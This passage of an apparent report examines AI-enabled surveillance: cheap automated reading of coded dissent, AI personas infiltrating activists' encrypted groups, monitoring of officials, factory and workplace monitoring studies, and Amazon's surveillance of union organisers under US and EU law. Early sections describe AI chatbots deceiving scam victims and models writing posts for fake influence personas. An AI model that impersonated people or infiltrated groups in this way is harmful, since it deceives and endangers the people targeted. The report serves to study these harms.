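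Censors can delete every post that says "good good good", even if some of the praise was real. Police who want to question the writers need to be right about each person, so false alarms would be a problem for them. Automated reading of coded speech is therefore likely to help censors sooner than it helps police make targeted arrests.

A fair test of whether a model can understand coded dissent would need posts whose writers had privately explained what they meant, mixed with innocent posts that use the same words. The codes would also have to be new, since a model may recognise "banana peel" as a reference to Xi Jinping only because news articles in its training data explain the joke. Even a new code may not protect people for long, because once a single censor or informer understands it, one added line of instructions can make a model look for it everywhere.

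### AI accounts inside private groups

A government that cannot read an encrypted group's messages from outside can try to join the group. Ball describes a hypothetical in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas in American cities. The personas build up a history of posts over several months, gain the trust of people organising against immigration raids, and enter their Signal and Telegram groups. The government then knows who is coming and where they will meet before anyone reaches the street. Ball argues that all the technology for this already exists.

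The documented cases contain parts of this scenario but not all of it. The S2T operator had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for invented people, some of whom supported the Iranian government and some of whom opposed it. Anthropic also found more than 255 synthetic accounts, apparently prepared for later use. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a company brochure that had advertised fake accounts for infiltrating private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and collecting their members' names. But Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used these later steps against real targets.

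In the Syrian case, someone approached real people under a false identity, but a human ran the operation with Claude's help. Claude refused the operator's requests to create fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic does not explain how the operator got access to the WhatsApp groups, so the case is not evidence that an AI persona persuaded anyone to let it in.

Criminals have gone further in automating false intimacy. OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which an AI chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating service and passed men in Indonesia on to Telegram, where human operators and automated messages continued the deception. Judging by their own records, the scammers were dealing with hundreds of men at a time, though OpenAI could not verify this. The men were hoping to meet someone, which made them easier to fool than activists who expect spies.

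An AI account in a protest group might not need to be very convincing, because large groups have members who hardly ever post, and an account that stays silent can still copy everything. At $1 per million tokens, reading 5,000 words of group messages a day would cost less than a cent. The Stasi had to recruit and supervise each of its informers, whereas one operator could keep accounts in hundreds of groups.

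Close friends can easily guard against AI infiltration because they know each other in person. A larger group could admit only people whom existing members have met, so an AI persona would need a human accomplice. But this rule would also exclude strangers, such as someone who has just moved to the city or seen a slogan on a toilet wall. AI infiltration therefore threatens people's ability to find one another more than it threatens conversation among close friends. Fear of infiltration could have the same effect even if no AI account ever joined a group. Such fear led the Zimbabwean activists to stop recruiting strangers.

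### Watching the officials

Nagawa, a researcher at Stanford University, argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026) that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. They resist by leaking documents, working slowly or refusing to cooperate. States now collect more data about their officials, and AI can combine records that used to be kept in separate systems, which lets leaders identify and punish many people they consider disloyal. Nagawa concludes that the laws protecting officials' independence need updating.

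If she is right, AI would reduce the dependence on unreliable enforcers, which Lian calls the last-mile problem. The public would also know less, because fewer officials would risk leaking files like those from Xinjiang.

Such monitoring might have failed to check the Xinjiang official's record that villagers were working in their fields, because the platform had lost track of them and a supervisor would have had no location data to compare it with. But an AI system could detect that one office hardly ever marked anyone as suspicious, or that it gave the same explanation every week. Officials there would then have had to vary their excuses or start reporting people again.

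An unusual record doesn't prove disloyalty. An office may clear nearly every alert because its villages are quiet. A leader who punishes loyal officials by mistake loses people he needs and frightens the rest, who may protect themselves by marking more villagers as suspicious. That would fill the system with false reports.

Officials supply much of the data that a leader would use to judge them. They type in explanations, count visits and write reports on their own success. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials already have reasons to manipulate such figures, and closer monitoring would give them more. AI can catch a lie that conflicts with another record, but it will have more trouble when a whole office agrees on a story.

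Someone must also act on the results. The investigators who receive a list of disloyal officials are officials themselves and may have friends on it. A leader can replace a few people each month, but he cannot dismiss half a police force and still have a working one. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will make a state's employees fully obedient. But a leader can still make an example of one person, and fear of that may be enough to stop an individual official from leaking a document.

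Officials are not always much of a check in the first place. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including the police platform in Xinjiang. It found that poor compliance by users, which made human oversight meaningless, was one of the features that enabled authoritarian practices. Requiring a person to review each alert gives no protection if the reviewer approves them all.

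A government can also reduce the risk of disobedience by employing fewer people. The religious affairs office that replaced teams of analysts with Claude has fewer people who might leak its dossiers. A model may refuse some of the work, but so far its refusals have been a weak substitute for an official's reluctance. OpenAI reports that in October 2025 ChatGPT refused to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. By the end of the month, the same user had returned and asked it to polish a report on how the campaign had gone.

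## Studies of monitored workers

Government officials are employees, so research on other employees offers some evidence of how officials would react to closer monitoring. Researchers have been able to study monitored workers more directly than monitored citizens. They have put observers on production lines, changed who could see whom, and measured the effects hour by hour.

### What workers hid in a Chinese phone factory

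The most detailed evidence comes from a plant in southern China that was then the second largest mobile phone factory in the world. Bernstein (2012) gives the company the pseudonym Precision in *The Transparency Paradox*. About 14,000 people worked there, on open floors as long as football fields. Hat colours showed each person's job and rank, and whiteboards and computers showed each production line's output. Managers thought this visibility was essential because it let them spot problems and copy improvements from one line to another.

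Bernstein, a Harvard researcher, would have stood out on the factory floor, so he placed three Chinese-born students among the new recruits. Only three senior managers knew who the students were. The students assembled phones for eleven working days, slept in the company dormitories, and used their breaks to record what they had seen.

Almost immediately, the other operators taught the students two ways to do their jobs, one for when a manager or customer was in sight and a faster one for the rest of the time. For example, operators were officially supposed to attach bar-code stickers to covers one at a time, then take every circuit board out of its rack again to scan it. When unwatched, they scanned the stickers on the roll, then put them on whole trays of covers. One student estimated that this let them apply stickers at least four times as fast.

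Operators also cut the fingertips off their protective gloves, and put on intact pairs when a customer came. One line had 17 people at 13 stations, although the rules allowed one person per station. When an important visitor was due, someone led the extra workers to a rest area. The person who filled in the whiteboard at the front of one line wrote down the target as the output, so the board showed the line meeting its target exactly every hour.

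The open floor made this easier, since operators could see a manager's hat from far away. Junior supervisors acted as lookouts, and the people who delivered materials brought news of visits. When an outsider approached, everyone switched to the official method and the line slowed down.

The operators earned a flat rate per shift, so they gained no money by working faster. They hid their methods because explaining them was troublesome. A woman promoted from the line to a training job said that managers would ask how much an idea was worth, and operators lacked the data to answer. Every line had a suggestion box, but all of them were empty. Line supervisors knew about the hidden methods but pretended not to when their own superiors were present, which one supervisor described as "keeping one eye closed and one eye open".

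In Scott's terms, operators on the lines had a public transcript and a hidden one, but they guarded the hidden one poorly. They watched for coloured hats but not for informers, and they revealed the hidden transcript to three strangers within days. Bernstein kept the workers' identities from the company, but a spy for the managers could have learned just as much.

### Curtains around the production lines

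Bernstein returned ten months later to run an experiment, with two new students on the lines. By then the largest group, about 16 lines, was making USB data cards. Each line had a day crew and a night crew, or 32 crews in all. He chose two lines at random for the experiment, which left 28 crews for comparison.

Bernstein had planned to make the work more visible. He asked engineers to hang a curtain between two neighbouring lines to keep the experimental lines separate from the others. When it went up, an operator told the student next to her that they would be far more productive with curtains all the way round. Bernstein dropped his plan and tested her idea instead. For five months the two lines worked surrounded by curtains, like those around a hospital bed, though managers could still walk in and computers still counted every card.

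The table gives average output in defect-free cards per hour.

| Lines and shift | Before the curtains | After |
|---|---|---|
| With curtains, both shifts | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| Without curtains, both shifts | 219.1 | 218.2 |
| With curtains, day | 220.1 | 233.1 |
| With curtains, night | 211.7 | 246.9 |
| Without curtains, day | 219.2 | 215.4 |
| Without curtains, night | 218.9 | 220.9 |

People may work harder because they know they are being studied. This is unlikely to explain the night shift's rise, which was larger than the day shift's, because the night workers believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing.

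Output on the curtained lines rose by 24 cards an hour while output on the others fell by about one. Bernstein puts the improvement at 10–15%. His more detailed calculations, which use daily or hourly output for each line, give a gain of about 15 to 17 cards, or roughly 7 to 8%. Only two lines had curtains, so a chance improvement on one of them could explain much of the difference. Bernstein also could not take the curtains down to see whether output fell again, because the managers did not want to disturb the lines during the busy season and the factory stopped making many of the cards afterward.

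### Why output rose

The operators said three changes contributed about equally. One was being able to deal with small problems as they arose. When work piled up at a station, people moved over to help, and in quiet periods they learned their neighbours' jobs. Most operators could not read the computers' English error messages, so they used to stop and wait for an engineer. On the first day behind the curtain, a junior supervisor had everyone copy the messages down, got a manager to translate them, and posted the translations beside the machine.

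Operators could also test an idea before they had to defend it. The students counted 16 innovations in the first week, some of which people had been waiting to try. Finally, the operators wasted less time on lookouts, performances and visitors who wandered over to chat.

The curtained lines soon became the loudest in the factory because people talked more. Operators moved the whiteboard outside the curtain, where it continued to show that they had met every target, and put the true count on screens inside. The curtains gave them privacy in the middle of the factory floor, but some complained that they could no longer see managers coming, and learned to watch for movement in the curtain.

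Hiding a better method is different from resisting, though. Unlike Scott's poachers, who took wood and game that landowners wanted to keep, these operators broke the rules to give the company more of what it wanted. Bernstein does not describe anyone using the curtain to discuss pay or plan a stoppage, and he saw no sign that it changed who had power in the factory. Older studies he cites are closer to Scott's idea. In the machine shop that Donald Roy and later Michael Burawoy studied, workers held back output, and did so more when managers were in sight.

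A crew that can hide four extra people and agree on false figures might also be able to prepare a strike without its managers noticing. But a crew at Precision could not have hidden a slowdown, because the computers would have recorded the missing cards within the hour. The curtain hid how people worked and what they said but not what they produced, which may be why the managers tolerated it.

That distinction is becoming harder for workers to rely on. *Making Transparency Transparent*, Bernstein's later review of management research, describes a shift from observing an organisation's results to observing the detailed activities of the individuals in it. A camera above each station, with software to compare every movement with the official method, would have exposed the sticker trick on the first day, even behind the curtain.

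### What pooled studies show

One factory may be unusual. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combines the results of many studies of electronic performance monitoring, which includes cameras, location tracking, call recording and software that logs what people do on a computer. It separates the studies by the stated purpose of the monitoring, what it recorded, and whether it was continuous.

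In that early version, with 73 samples, monitored people did slightly better at their assigned tasks. Ravid's team published a larger analysis in 2022, covering more than 23,000 people. But Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports that this analysis found no correlation between monitoring and performance, while stress tended to increase whatever form the monitoring took. Workers who understood how their employer was monitoring them and what it would do with the data were more satisfied and thought the monitoring was fairer than those who had received little explanation.

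*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples and also looked at rule-breaking, such as working less than agreed, wasting the employer's resources and using the internet for private purposes. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% interval |
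|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Rule-breaking | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These relationships are weak. With equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored workers, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored workers had above-average stress, compared with 46% of the others. The effects may be larger in real jobs. The correlation with stress was 0.16 in field studies but zero in laboratory studies. In one laboratory experiment in this literature, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, so they had little reason to worry about a supervisor's long-term opinion of them.

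The result on rule-breaking needs the most care because nearly all the evidence comes from workplaces where monitoring was not randomly assigned. Managers may install cameras because employees are already misbehaving. The figures on secret police in Upper Silesia have the same weakness. Experiments offer some evidence that monitoring itself can encourage rule-breaking. Mellor (2022) reports an experiment with 200 American employees, in which those who knew they were under electronic surveillance cheated more on a series of tasks than those who had not been told of any. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies in which performance fell and misconduct rose when supervisors used monitoring to control people.

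Some of this misconduct would count as infrapolitics, but someone who shops online during office hours may just be bored. The surveys record what people did but not why, so they cannot show how much of it was protest.

The effect of monitoring also seems to weaken over time. König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, reviewed the wider research and again judged the overall effect on performance to be neutral. He also co-wrote the 2022 meta-analysis, so his review is not entirely independent of it. He told Scientific American that workers may briefly try harder but then return to their usual routines. Even police officers who wear body cameras seem not to behave very differently in the long run.

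Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues combined date from 2009 or earlier, when a recording usually had no consequences unless a supervisor looked at it. Workers could get used to a camera partly because nobody looked at most of the footage.

### How hiding leads to more surveillance

Unlike the operators at Precision, who hid as a group and got more done, officers who screen passengers at American airports hid alone, and their managers responded by watching them more. *A Self-Fulfilling Cycle of Coercive Surveillance* (Anteby and Chan, 2018) explains how this happened. The research included interviews with 89 screeners and managers at one large urban airport (*Curtis Chan*, Boston College).

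In 2009 the Transportation Security Administration received more than 7,000 complaints about belongings that had disappeared during screening, according to Boston University's *I spy with my camera eye*. Managers thought airline staff were more likely to be the thieves, but installed cameras at the checkpoints in response. Screeners believed that managers then began searching the footage for minor offences, such as reading a newspaper or checking a phone.

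The screeners told the researchers that management saw everything they did but hardly ever noticed them. They meant that a camera might catch a mistake, but nobody remarked when they helped a distressed passenger. Many concluded that the cameras were there to catch them out. They took longer breaks and extra trips to the toilet, went for walks, and avoided talking to supervisors. Screeners who kept disappearing seemed to managers to have something to hide, so managers increased the surveillance, which gave the screeners more reason to stay out of sight.

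This account depends on how people at one airport explained themselves, and some managers may have had good reason to be suspicious. But police in Xinjiang reasoned similarly when they treated switching off a phone as grounds for investigating its owner. People have to stay visible to look innocent when those watching them treat avoiding surveillance as evidence of guilt.

The screeners' methods did little for them as a group. Someone who spends ten minutes in a toilet cubicle escapes the cameras but has nobody to talk to. The operators behind the curtain were together, so they could plan and teach.

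### Truck drivers and call-centre staff

Long-distance truck drivers in the United States used to record their hours on paper, which made it easy to hide extra hours. Most now have to use electronic logs linked to the engine. A 2020 study described by Scientific American found that electronically monitored drivers were less likely to exceed the daily limit on driving hours but more likely to crash. One plausible reason is that many drivers are paid by the mile, so those who can no longer work extra hours have to drive more miles in each hour. If so, monitoring reduced violations of the limit but not the financial pressure that led to them.

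Call centres were an early test of the idea that computers could make supervision complete, because the system that delivers each call can also time and record it. In 2000 the British researchers Peter Bain and Phil Taylor disputed that idea with evidence from a call centre whose staff still resisted, both individually and together. Supervisors at the time could listen to only a small sample of calls. Software can now transcribe and score every call, but colleagues can still compare grievances outside work.

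### Workplaces that use AI

Employers have begun to use AI for monitoring that supervisors once did themselves. Scientific American reports that in 2026 Burger King announced an assistant called Patty, which listens through staff headsets and tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you". AI-powered systems increasingly monitor delivery drivers, and Amazon tracks many warehouse employees continuously through their scanners, badges and workstations. A manager once had to stand nearby to hear whether a cashier was polite. A headset that listens for courtesy all day could also pick up what cashiers say to each other between customers.

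Most recent studies test monitoring software in general, so they cannot show what AI adds. In a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers, the best performers were allowed to turn off the monitoring software. Their productivity fell by nearly 20% when they were given no explanation, but it did not fall when they were told they had earned the privilege through good work. The first result is evidence that monitoring can keep people working, an effect that the averages in the meta-analyses may hide. The second suggests that people respond to what they think being monitored implies about them, as the airport screeners did.

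FAU's *Article published* (2025) describes a study of 886 people who read about imagined workplaces. Participants found monitoring more invasive, worried more about being judged and accepted it less when managers had access to the data. Employers may therefore meet less resistance if software monitors workers and managers receive only a score. Yet the software could cover far more of the working day than a manager did, and someone could still lose their job over a bad score.

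Some office workers have won concessions by objecting openly. In April 2026, Meta began extensive monitoring of employees' computer activity to train AI agents. *Employee Monitoring and Your New AI Supervisor* (Arnet, 2026) describes how the company allowed staff 30-minute breaks from the surveillance after they continued to complain. The employees could complain while being monitored without disguising what they thought. But Meta still decides when the monitoring stops, and colleagues can use the breaks to talk privately only if they can take them together.

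Other workers have found less support. Duong, a pharmacist quoted in Fortune (2026), said relentless pressure under monitoring left her feeling "almost completely hopeless". She spoke up hoping her colleagues would too, but few did. She went on medical leave and says her employer later dismissed her. A threshold model of protest would treat her as a first mover. The article does not show whether her colleagues disagreed with her or were afraid to follow.

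### How employers' power differs from a state's

An employer can usually punish a critic only by making the job worse or ending it, so a worker who can easily find another job has less to fear from even perfect surveillance. In Fortune (2023), Karen Levy, a Cornell researcher known for her work on truckers' electronic logs, warned that managers who monitor too much may lose people to employers who respect them more. American employers had 11 million vacancies at the time. An East German who lost a promotion because of a Stasi report had far fewer alternatives, since the state controlled most of the economy.

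Quitting protects the person who leaves more than it helps those who stay. About 6% of operators at Precision left each month, so if each had the same chance of leaving, about half would be gone within a year. The angriest workers may leave first, and with them the people most likely to have organised the others. New arrivals at Precision learned the lines' secrets quickly, but it probably takes more than a few weeks to trust someone enough to plan a strike with them.

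During working hours, an employer may know more about a person than a police force does. In 2022 a New York Times investigation found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked the productivity of individual workers, often in real time. Employers also know what each worker should be doing, so warehouse software can flag a gap of five minutes. A government has no such standard for how a citizen should spend an evening. Wrongly flagging someone also usually does an employer much less harm than it does a government, because the employer can often replace the worker.

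Most workers can get away from this observation after a shift and talk in a bar or at home. Operators at Precision had less separation between work and home. They were migrants who slept in company dormitories and ate in the company canteen, so losing the job also meant losing a place to live. The dormitories did give them roommates, whereas a freelancer on Upwork has a private home but may never have met anyone else who works for the same client.

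## Monitoring of worker organising, and the laws that limit it

People who want to form a union have to win over many colleagues, including strangers. In the United States, a union normally needs signatures from at least 30% of the workers involved before the government will hold an election. In a warehouse of 1,000 people, that is 300 signatures, too many for all the signers to know and trust one another.

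An organising campaign cannot stay secret for long. Even if each worker approached had only a 1% chance of telling a manager, the chance of exposure would reach 63% after a hundred conversations. Organisers therefore need enough time to find out who agrees with them before the employer knows whom to watch, transfer or dismiss.

Jennifer Abruzzo was chief prosecutor at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces the right to organise, when she wrote *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (2022). In it, she called conversations about unions and working conditions "a necessary precursor to group action". She warned that monitoring could prevent these conversations, especially if it extended to breaks, and that a pace of work that stopped people taking breaks together could do the same.

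Break rooms and car parks are useful to organisers because workers who don't know each other meet there. A company chat system such as Slack also reaches people who work from home, but the employer holds the messages. Private messaging groups and people's homes are safer, but an organiser first needs a colleague's number or address. In March 2023, two days before a union rally at its air cargo hub in northern Kentucky, Amazon texted employees to caution them against sharing their contact details.

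### What Amazon recorded about union supporters

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC and its subsidiary, Amazon Air*, NLRB judge Amchan (2025) treated that text as evidence of hostility to the union. The decision also describes Amazon's security logs from the rally, which recorded Griffin Ritze, a leading organiser, walking through the car park at 2:31 pm and people signing union cards at 3:47 pm. Amchan found that Amazon also monitored social media posts by the union and its supporters, and that its corporate staff ran surveillance of union activity at this and other sites.

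That November, employees set up a large table and an easel in the parking garage. Managers and guards wrote down names and repeatedly demanded the employees' identity badges, although they already knew several of the employees and nobody needed a badge to be there. Amazon then called employees to interviews, asked who had put up the table and who else had been present, and gave 11 people final written warnings. Amchan ruled that the badge checks, the questions and the warnings were illegal.

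These employees were organising openly, so the badge checks served mainly to intimidate them. The interviews were a greater threat to quieter supporters, because a truthful answer could have exposed someone the company did not know about.

Amchan rejected the claim of another employee, Edward Clarke, whom Amazon dismissed two months after the union posted a video of him supporting the union. Amazon later monitored the social media where the video appeared, but there was no evidence that any manager had seen it before the dismissal. Workers who say they lost their jobs for organising generally have to show that the employer knew they were organising. Secret monitoring therefore makes it harder to hold an employer responsible for how it uses the information.

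Amazon managers in Italy kept written notes on individual workers' union activity. *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (2026), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, describes what the authority's inspectors found at a warehouse near Rome with about 1,822 employees. Software linked to the attendance system prompted managers to talk to a worker, for example after an unplanned absence. One trigger was the Bradford Factor, a score that multiplies a person's total days off by the square of the number of separate absences. Ten single-day absences score 1,000, while one ten-day absence scores 10.

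Managers typed what they learned into each employee's record. One wrote that an employee was definitely involved in a union and that their behaviour needed monitoring. Another recorded what an employee had said about a union meeting. A third wrote that an employee's strike-related absences had stopped after their last conversation. The conversation may have discouraged the employee from striking, though the strikes may simply have ended. Managers also recorded who took breaks together, and that one employee had trouble with colleagues because of rumours that the employee was informing on them.

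Operations managers could read the notes on everyone at the site, and Amazon's policy was to keep the notes for up to ten years after an employee left. Four cameras also showed people entering the toilets and the break area clearly enough to identify them, despite a filter that partly blurred the picture. Amazon said it was examining the authority's order "with the utmost attention", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog bans Amazon logistics unit from using staff personal data* (2026).

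### Scoring sites for union risk

Employers can also identify where a union is likely to form without listening in on workers. In 2020 Business Insider revealed that Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, was using a heat map to score each of its 510 stores. Computer Weekly's *Amazon’s Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts* reports that the scores combined more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, "loyalty", racial diversity and calls to a human resources tip line. According to the Daily Dot, they also included local poverty and the distance to the nearest union office. It quotes the map's stated purpose as "to identify stores at risk of unionization" so that the company could send resources there early.

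A leaked Amazon memo, described in an article on Rutgers University's website, asked for money and staff to map about 40 datasets. Around half concerned unions or employee issues such as compulsory overtime and safety incidents. One tracked the flow of union grant money, and another covered organising at Whole Foods.

A store score does not identify the organisers, so it is less useful for targeted repression than a list of names. Managers could respond to a high score by fixing the rota or raising pay, which would be closer to what Xu calls co-optation. They could also send in anti-union consultants before employees had discussed a union. Keeping conversations private does not protect workers from this kind of prediction, because the employer can make it from records it already has.

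Amazon's monitoring may since have become more detailed. *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (Rosenblum, 2026) reports on internal documents that a Canadian labour board obtained, and argues that the company uses AI to stop unions before they form. Documents about how closely a company tracks its workers are good evidence of its capabilities but weaker evidence of its purpose, since warehouses also track workers to measure their output.

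### Software that reads workplace messages

An employer already has the messages its staff send on its chat system, and AI can read them as cheaply as it can read a city's messages. If each of 10,000 employees sent and received 2,000 words a day, reading a year of these messages would cost about $7,000 at $1 per million tokens.

Companies were buying software to monitor workers before today's AI models existed. CNBC's *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI*, from February 2024, describes customers of Aware, a start-up. Delta used Aware's software to follow trends and sentiment among staff and to keep legal records. AstraZeneca said it used the software to search records but not to analyse sentiment. Aware said that Walmart, T-Mobile, Chevron and Starbucks used its products for risk and compliance work.

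Aware's chief executive said the software continuously tracked sentiment and "toxicity". He said it could identify what a bank's employees were discussing if they suddenly became more positive, according to TechSpot's *Real-time, AI monitoring at work*. In a brochure, Aware lists private one-to-one and group chats among the messages covered and claims that its model judges sentiment as well as people do. The analytics did not name individuals, but a separate search tool could name them in cases of extreme threats or other risks the client had defined in advance.

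This reporting does not show that any of these companies used Aware against a union. But the client chooses which risks Aware flags, and adding talk of a petition to a list that already includes harassment and threats would take little technical work.

By 2026 the trade press routinely covered such monitoring. Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) quotes Benjamin Granger of the employee-survey company Qualtrics, who thinks listening becomes monitoring when it is secret. The article also says that AI can now read emotion and intent in workplace chat. But Green's *Employee listening* (2026) reports that sentiment analysis can detect that a team's mood is falling without revealing why. This limitation matters less when a language model can read the complaints themselves, provided that workers still write them where the employer can see them.

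### Couriers' and drivers' chat groups

Food couriers and ride-hailing drivers have no break room, and the app usually shows them customers but not colleagues. To talk away from management, many have exchanged numbers outside restaurants and set up groups on WhatsApp, Telegram or Facebook. Arianna Tassinari and Vincenzo Maccarrone studied couriers in Italy and Britain and found that such groups, and the places where couriers waited together, helped turn individual complaints into collective action.

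In August 2016, Deliveroo couriers in London struck for about six days over a plan to replace hourly pay with a fee for each delivery. The company then said existing couriers would not have to accept the new terms. Foodora couriers in Turin protested over pay that October and won a higher rate per delivery, but some said the company stopped giving them work afterwards. The couriers' groups had helped them act together but did not protect them once they protested in public.

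Researchers are more likely to study driver groups that organise a strike than the many that only discuss traffic and broken phones. Michael Maffie's survey of American ride-hailing drivers avoids some of this bias. Drivers who communicated more often with other drivers online tended to view unions more favourably. But drivers who already wanted a union may have been more eager to find one another, and a favourable opinion of unions does not mean a driver will strike.

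Large groups also make their leaders conspicuous. Chen Guojiang, a courier in Beijing, ran WeChat groups with more than 10,000 members, where he helped couriers with disputes and criticised the delivery platforms. The groups were outside the platforms' systems, but police detained him in February 2021 and held him for almost a year.

### The American rule against spying on organisers

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who organise or act together over pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. It does not cover independent contractors, which is how American companies classify most app-based drivers.

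Employers may not introduce monitoring in response to organising, or use existing cameras and social media to look for it. In one case Abruzzo cites, the Board ruled against a company that had reviewed break-room footage to see who was handing out union literature. The law also prohibits a workplace version of the "panopticon bluff". Another employer broke the law just by telling workers that voice-activated cameras were monitoring union activity.

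The rule depends heavily on why the employer is watching. Software that scans every message for harassment may be legal even if it discourages union talk as much as software bought to do so. Workers also have limited rights to organise on company systems. Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row* reports that the Board upheld a Tesla rule restricting use of its technology at a New York plant where employees were organising.

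To close this gap, Abruzzo proposed that the Board consider all of an employer's monitoring together and presume a violation if it would tend to stop a reasonable employee from organising. The employer would then have to show that it had a legitimate need which less harmful methods could not meet. If that need outweighed the workers' rights, the employer could continue monitoring, but would normally have to tell workers what technology it used, why, and what it did with the information.

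As a prosecutor, she could ask the Board to adopt this test but could not impose it. Her successor withdrew the memo on 14 February 2025, according to the NLRB's *General Counsel Memos*. The withdrawal left the older decisions against spying on organisers in force.

Enforcement is slow. The Kentucky ruling came more than two years after the rally, and the Board can still overturn its judges' decisions. In another case, Amazon workers challenged a nationwide rule that bars employees from the company's buildings before and after their shifts. The rule makes it harder to meet people from other shifts in a break room. Amazon introduced it in June 2022, three months after a union won a vote at its Staten Island warehouse by 2,654 to 2,131.

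Muhl (2025), in *Amazon.com Services LLC*, accepted that Amazon had safety reasons for the rule, including a tornado that killed six people at one of its sites. But he found that managers illegally stopped off-duty workers from organising in car parks and sometimes called the police. The case began in August 2022 and was still open in June 2026, according to the NLRB's *Amazon.com Services LLC*. At the Kentucky hub, Amchan ruled that Amazon illegally used the same rule to keep union supporters out of a walkway.

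The Board can order an employer to reinstate a worker and pay lost wages, but it cannot fine the employer. An employer that spies on organisers without dismissing anyone may only have to stop and post a notice. In February 2026, the current chief prosecutor, Crystal Carey, told staff to pursue fewer cases over workplace rules when there is no evidence that the rules caused harm or were enforced, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Legal Chief Calls for Lighter Policing of Workplace Rules* (2026). Rules that deter workers from speaking up could then go unchallenged, because workers who stay silent have no punishment to report.

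### European limits on platforms and AI

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes much closer to protecting offstage space by name. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Under Article 7, a platform's automated systems may not:

- process data about workers' private conversations, including those with each other and their representatives;
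- collect personal data while someone is neither working nor offering to work;
- use personal data to predict whether people will exercise rights such as joining a union or taking collective action;
- infer someone's union membership, political opinions or emotional state.

The directive also requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact each other, which the platform may not monitor. This would help couriers who have never met, but they might not trust a channel supplied by the company, and many might use it only to exchange phone numbers.

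These bans apply to automated systems, so they would not stop a manager from joining a WhatsApp group under a false name. They also do not cover conventional employers such as the supermarket chain Whole Foods. A platform might also argue that it could still score whole cities for strike risk using anonymous totals, because these contain no personal data.

Most workers cannot yet rely on the Platform Work Directive. All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write it into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December, and the fourth country appears to be Lithuania, judging by Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). The Czech government has drafted a law and wants its main provisions in force from January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses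 implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). The European Commission can take late countries to court, but a courier generally cannot sue a private platform under the directive until her country has written it into national law.

The EU's AI Act also covers ordinary workplaces. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. But the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm. Under the Commission's guidance, it does not cover analysis of what people write. The ban therefore stops an employer from using AI to detect anger in a worker's voice, but not in her Slack messages.

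The Act also classes AI as high-risk if it is used to hire workers, allocate tasks according to their behaviour or evaluate their performance. Employers may still use such AI, but they will have to tell workers about it and assign competent people to oversee it. An amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

For now, workers in Europe depend more on older laws. The Italian authority acted against Amazon under EU data protection rules and a 1970 Italian law that forbids employers from investigating matters irrelevant to someone's ability to do the job. It banned the use of the notes and the four cameras with immediate effect, and gave Amazon seven days to report on its other Italian sites that used the software. It could still fine Amazon.

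The authority issued its order 12 days after the inspection ended. It had opened the case itself after media reports, so no employee had to come forward and risk becoming the subject of another note. But managers had been writing such notes since 2022, nearly four years before the authority intervened.
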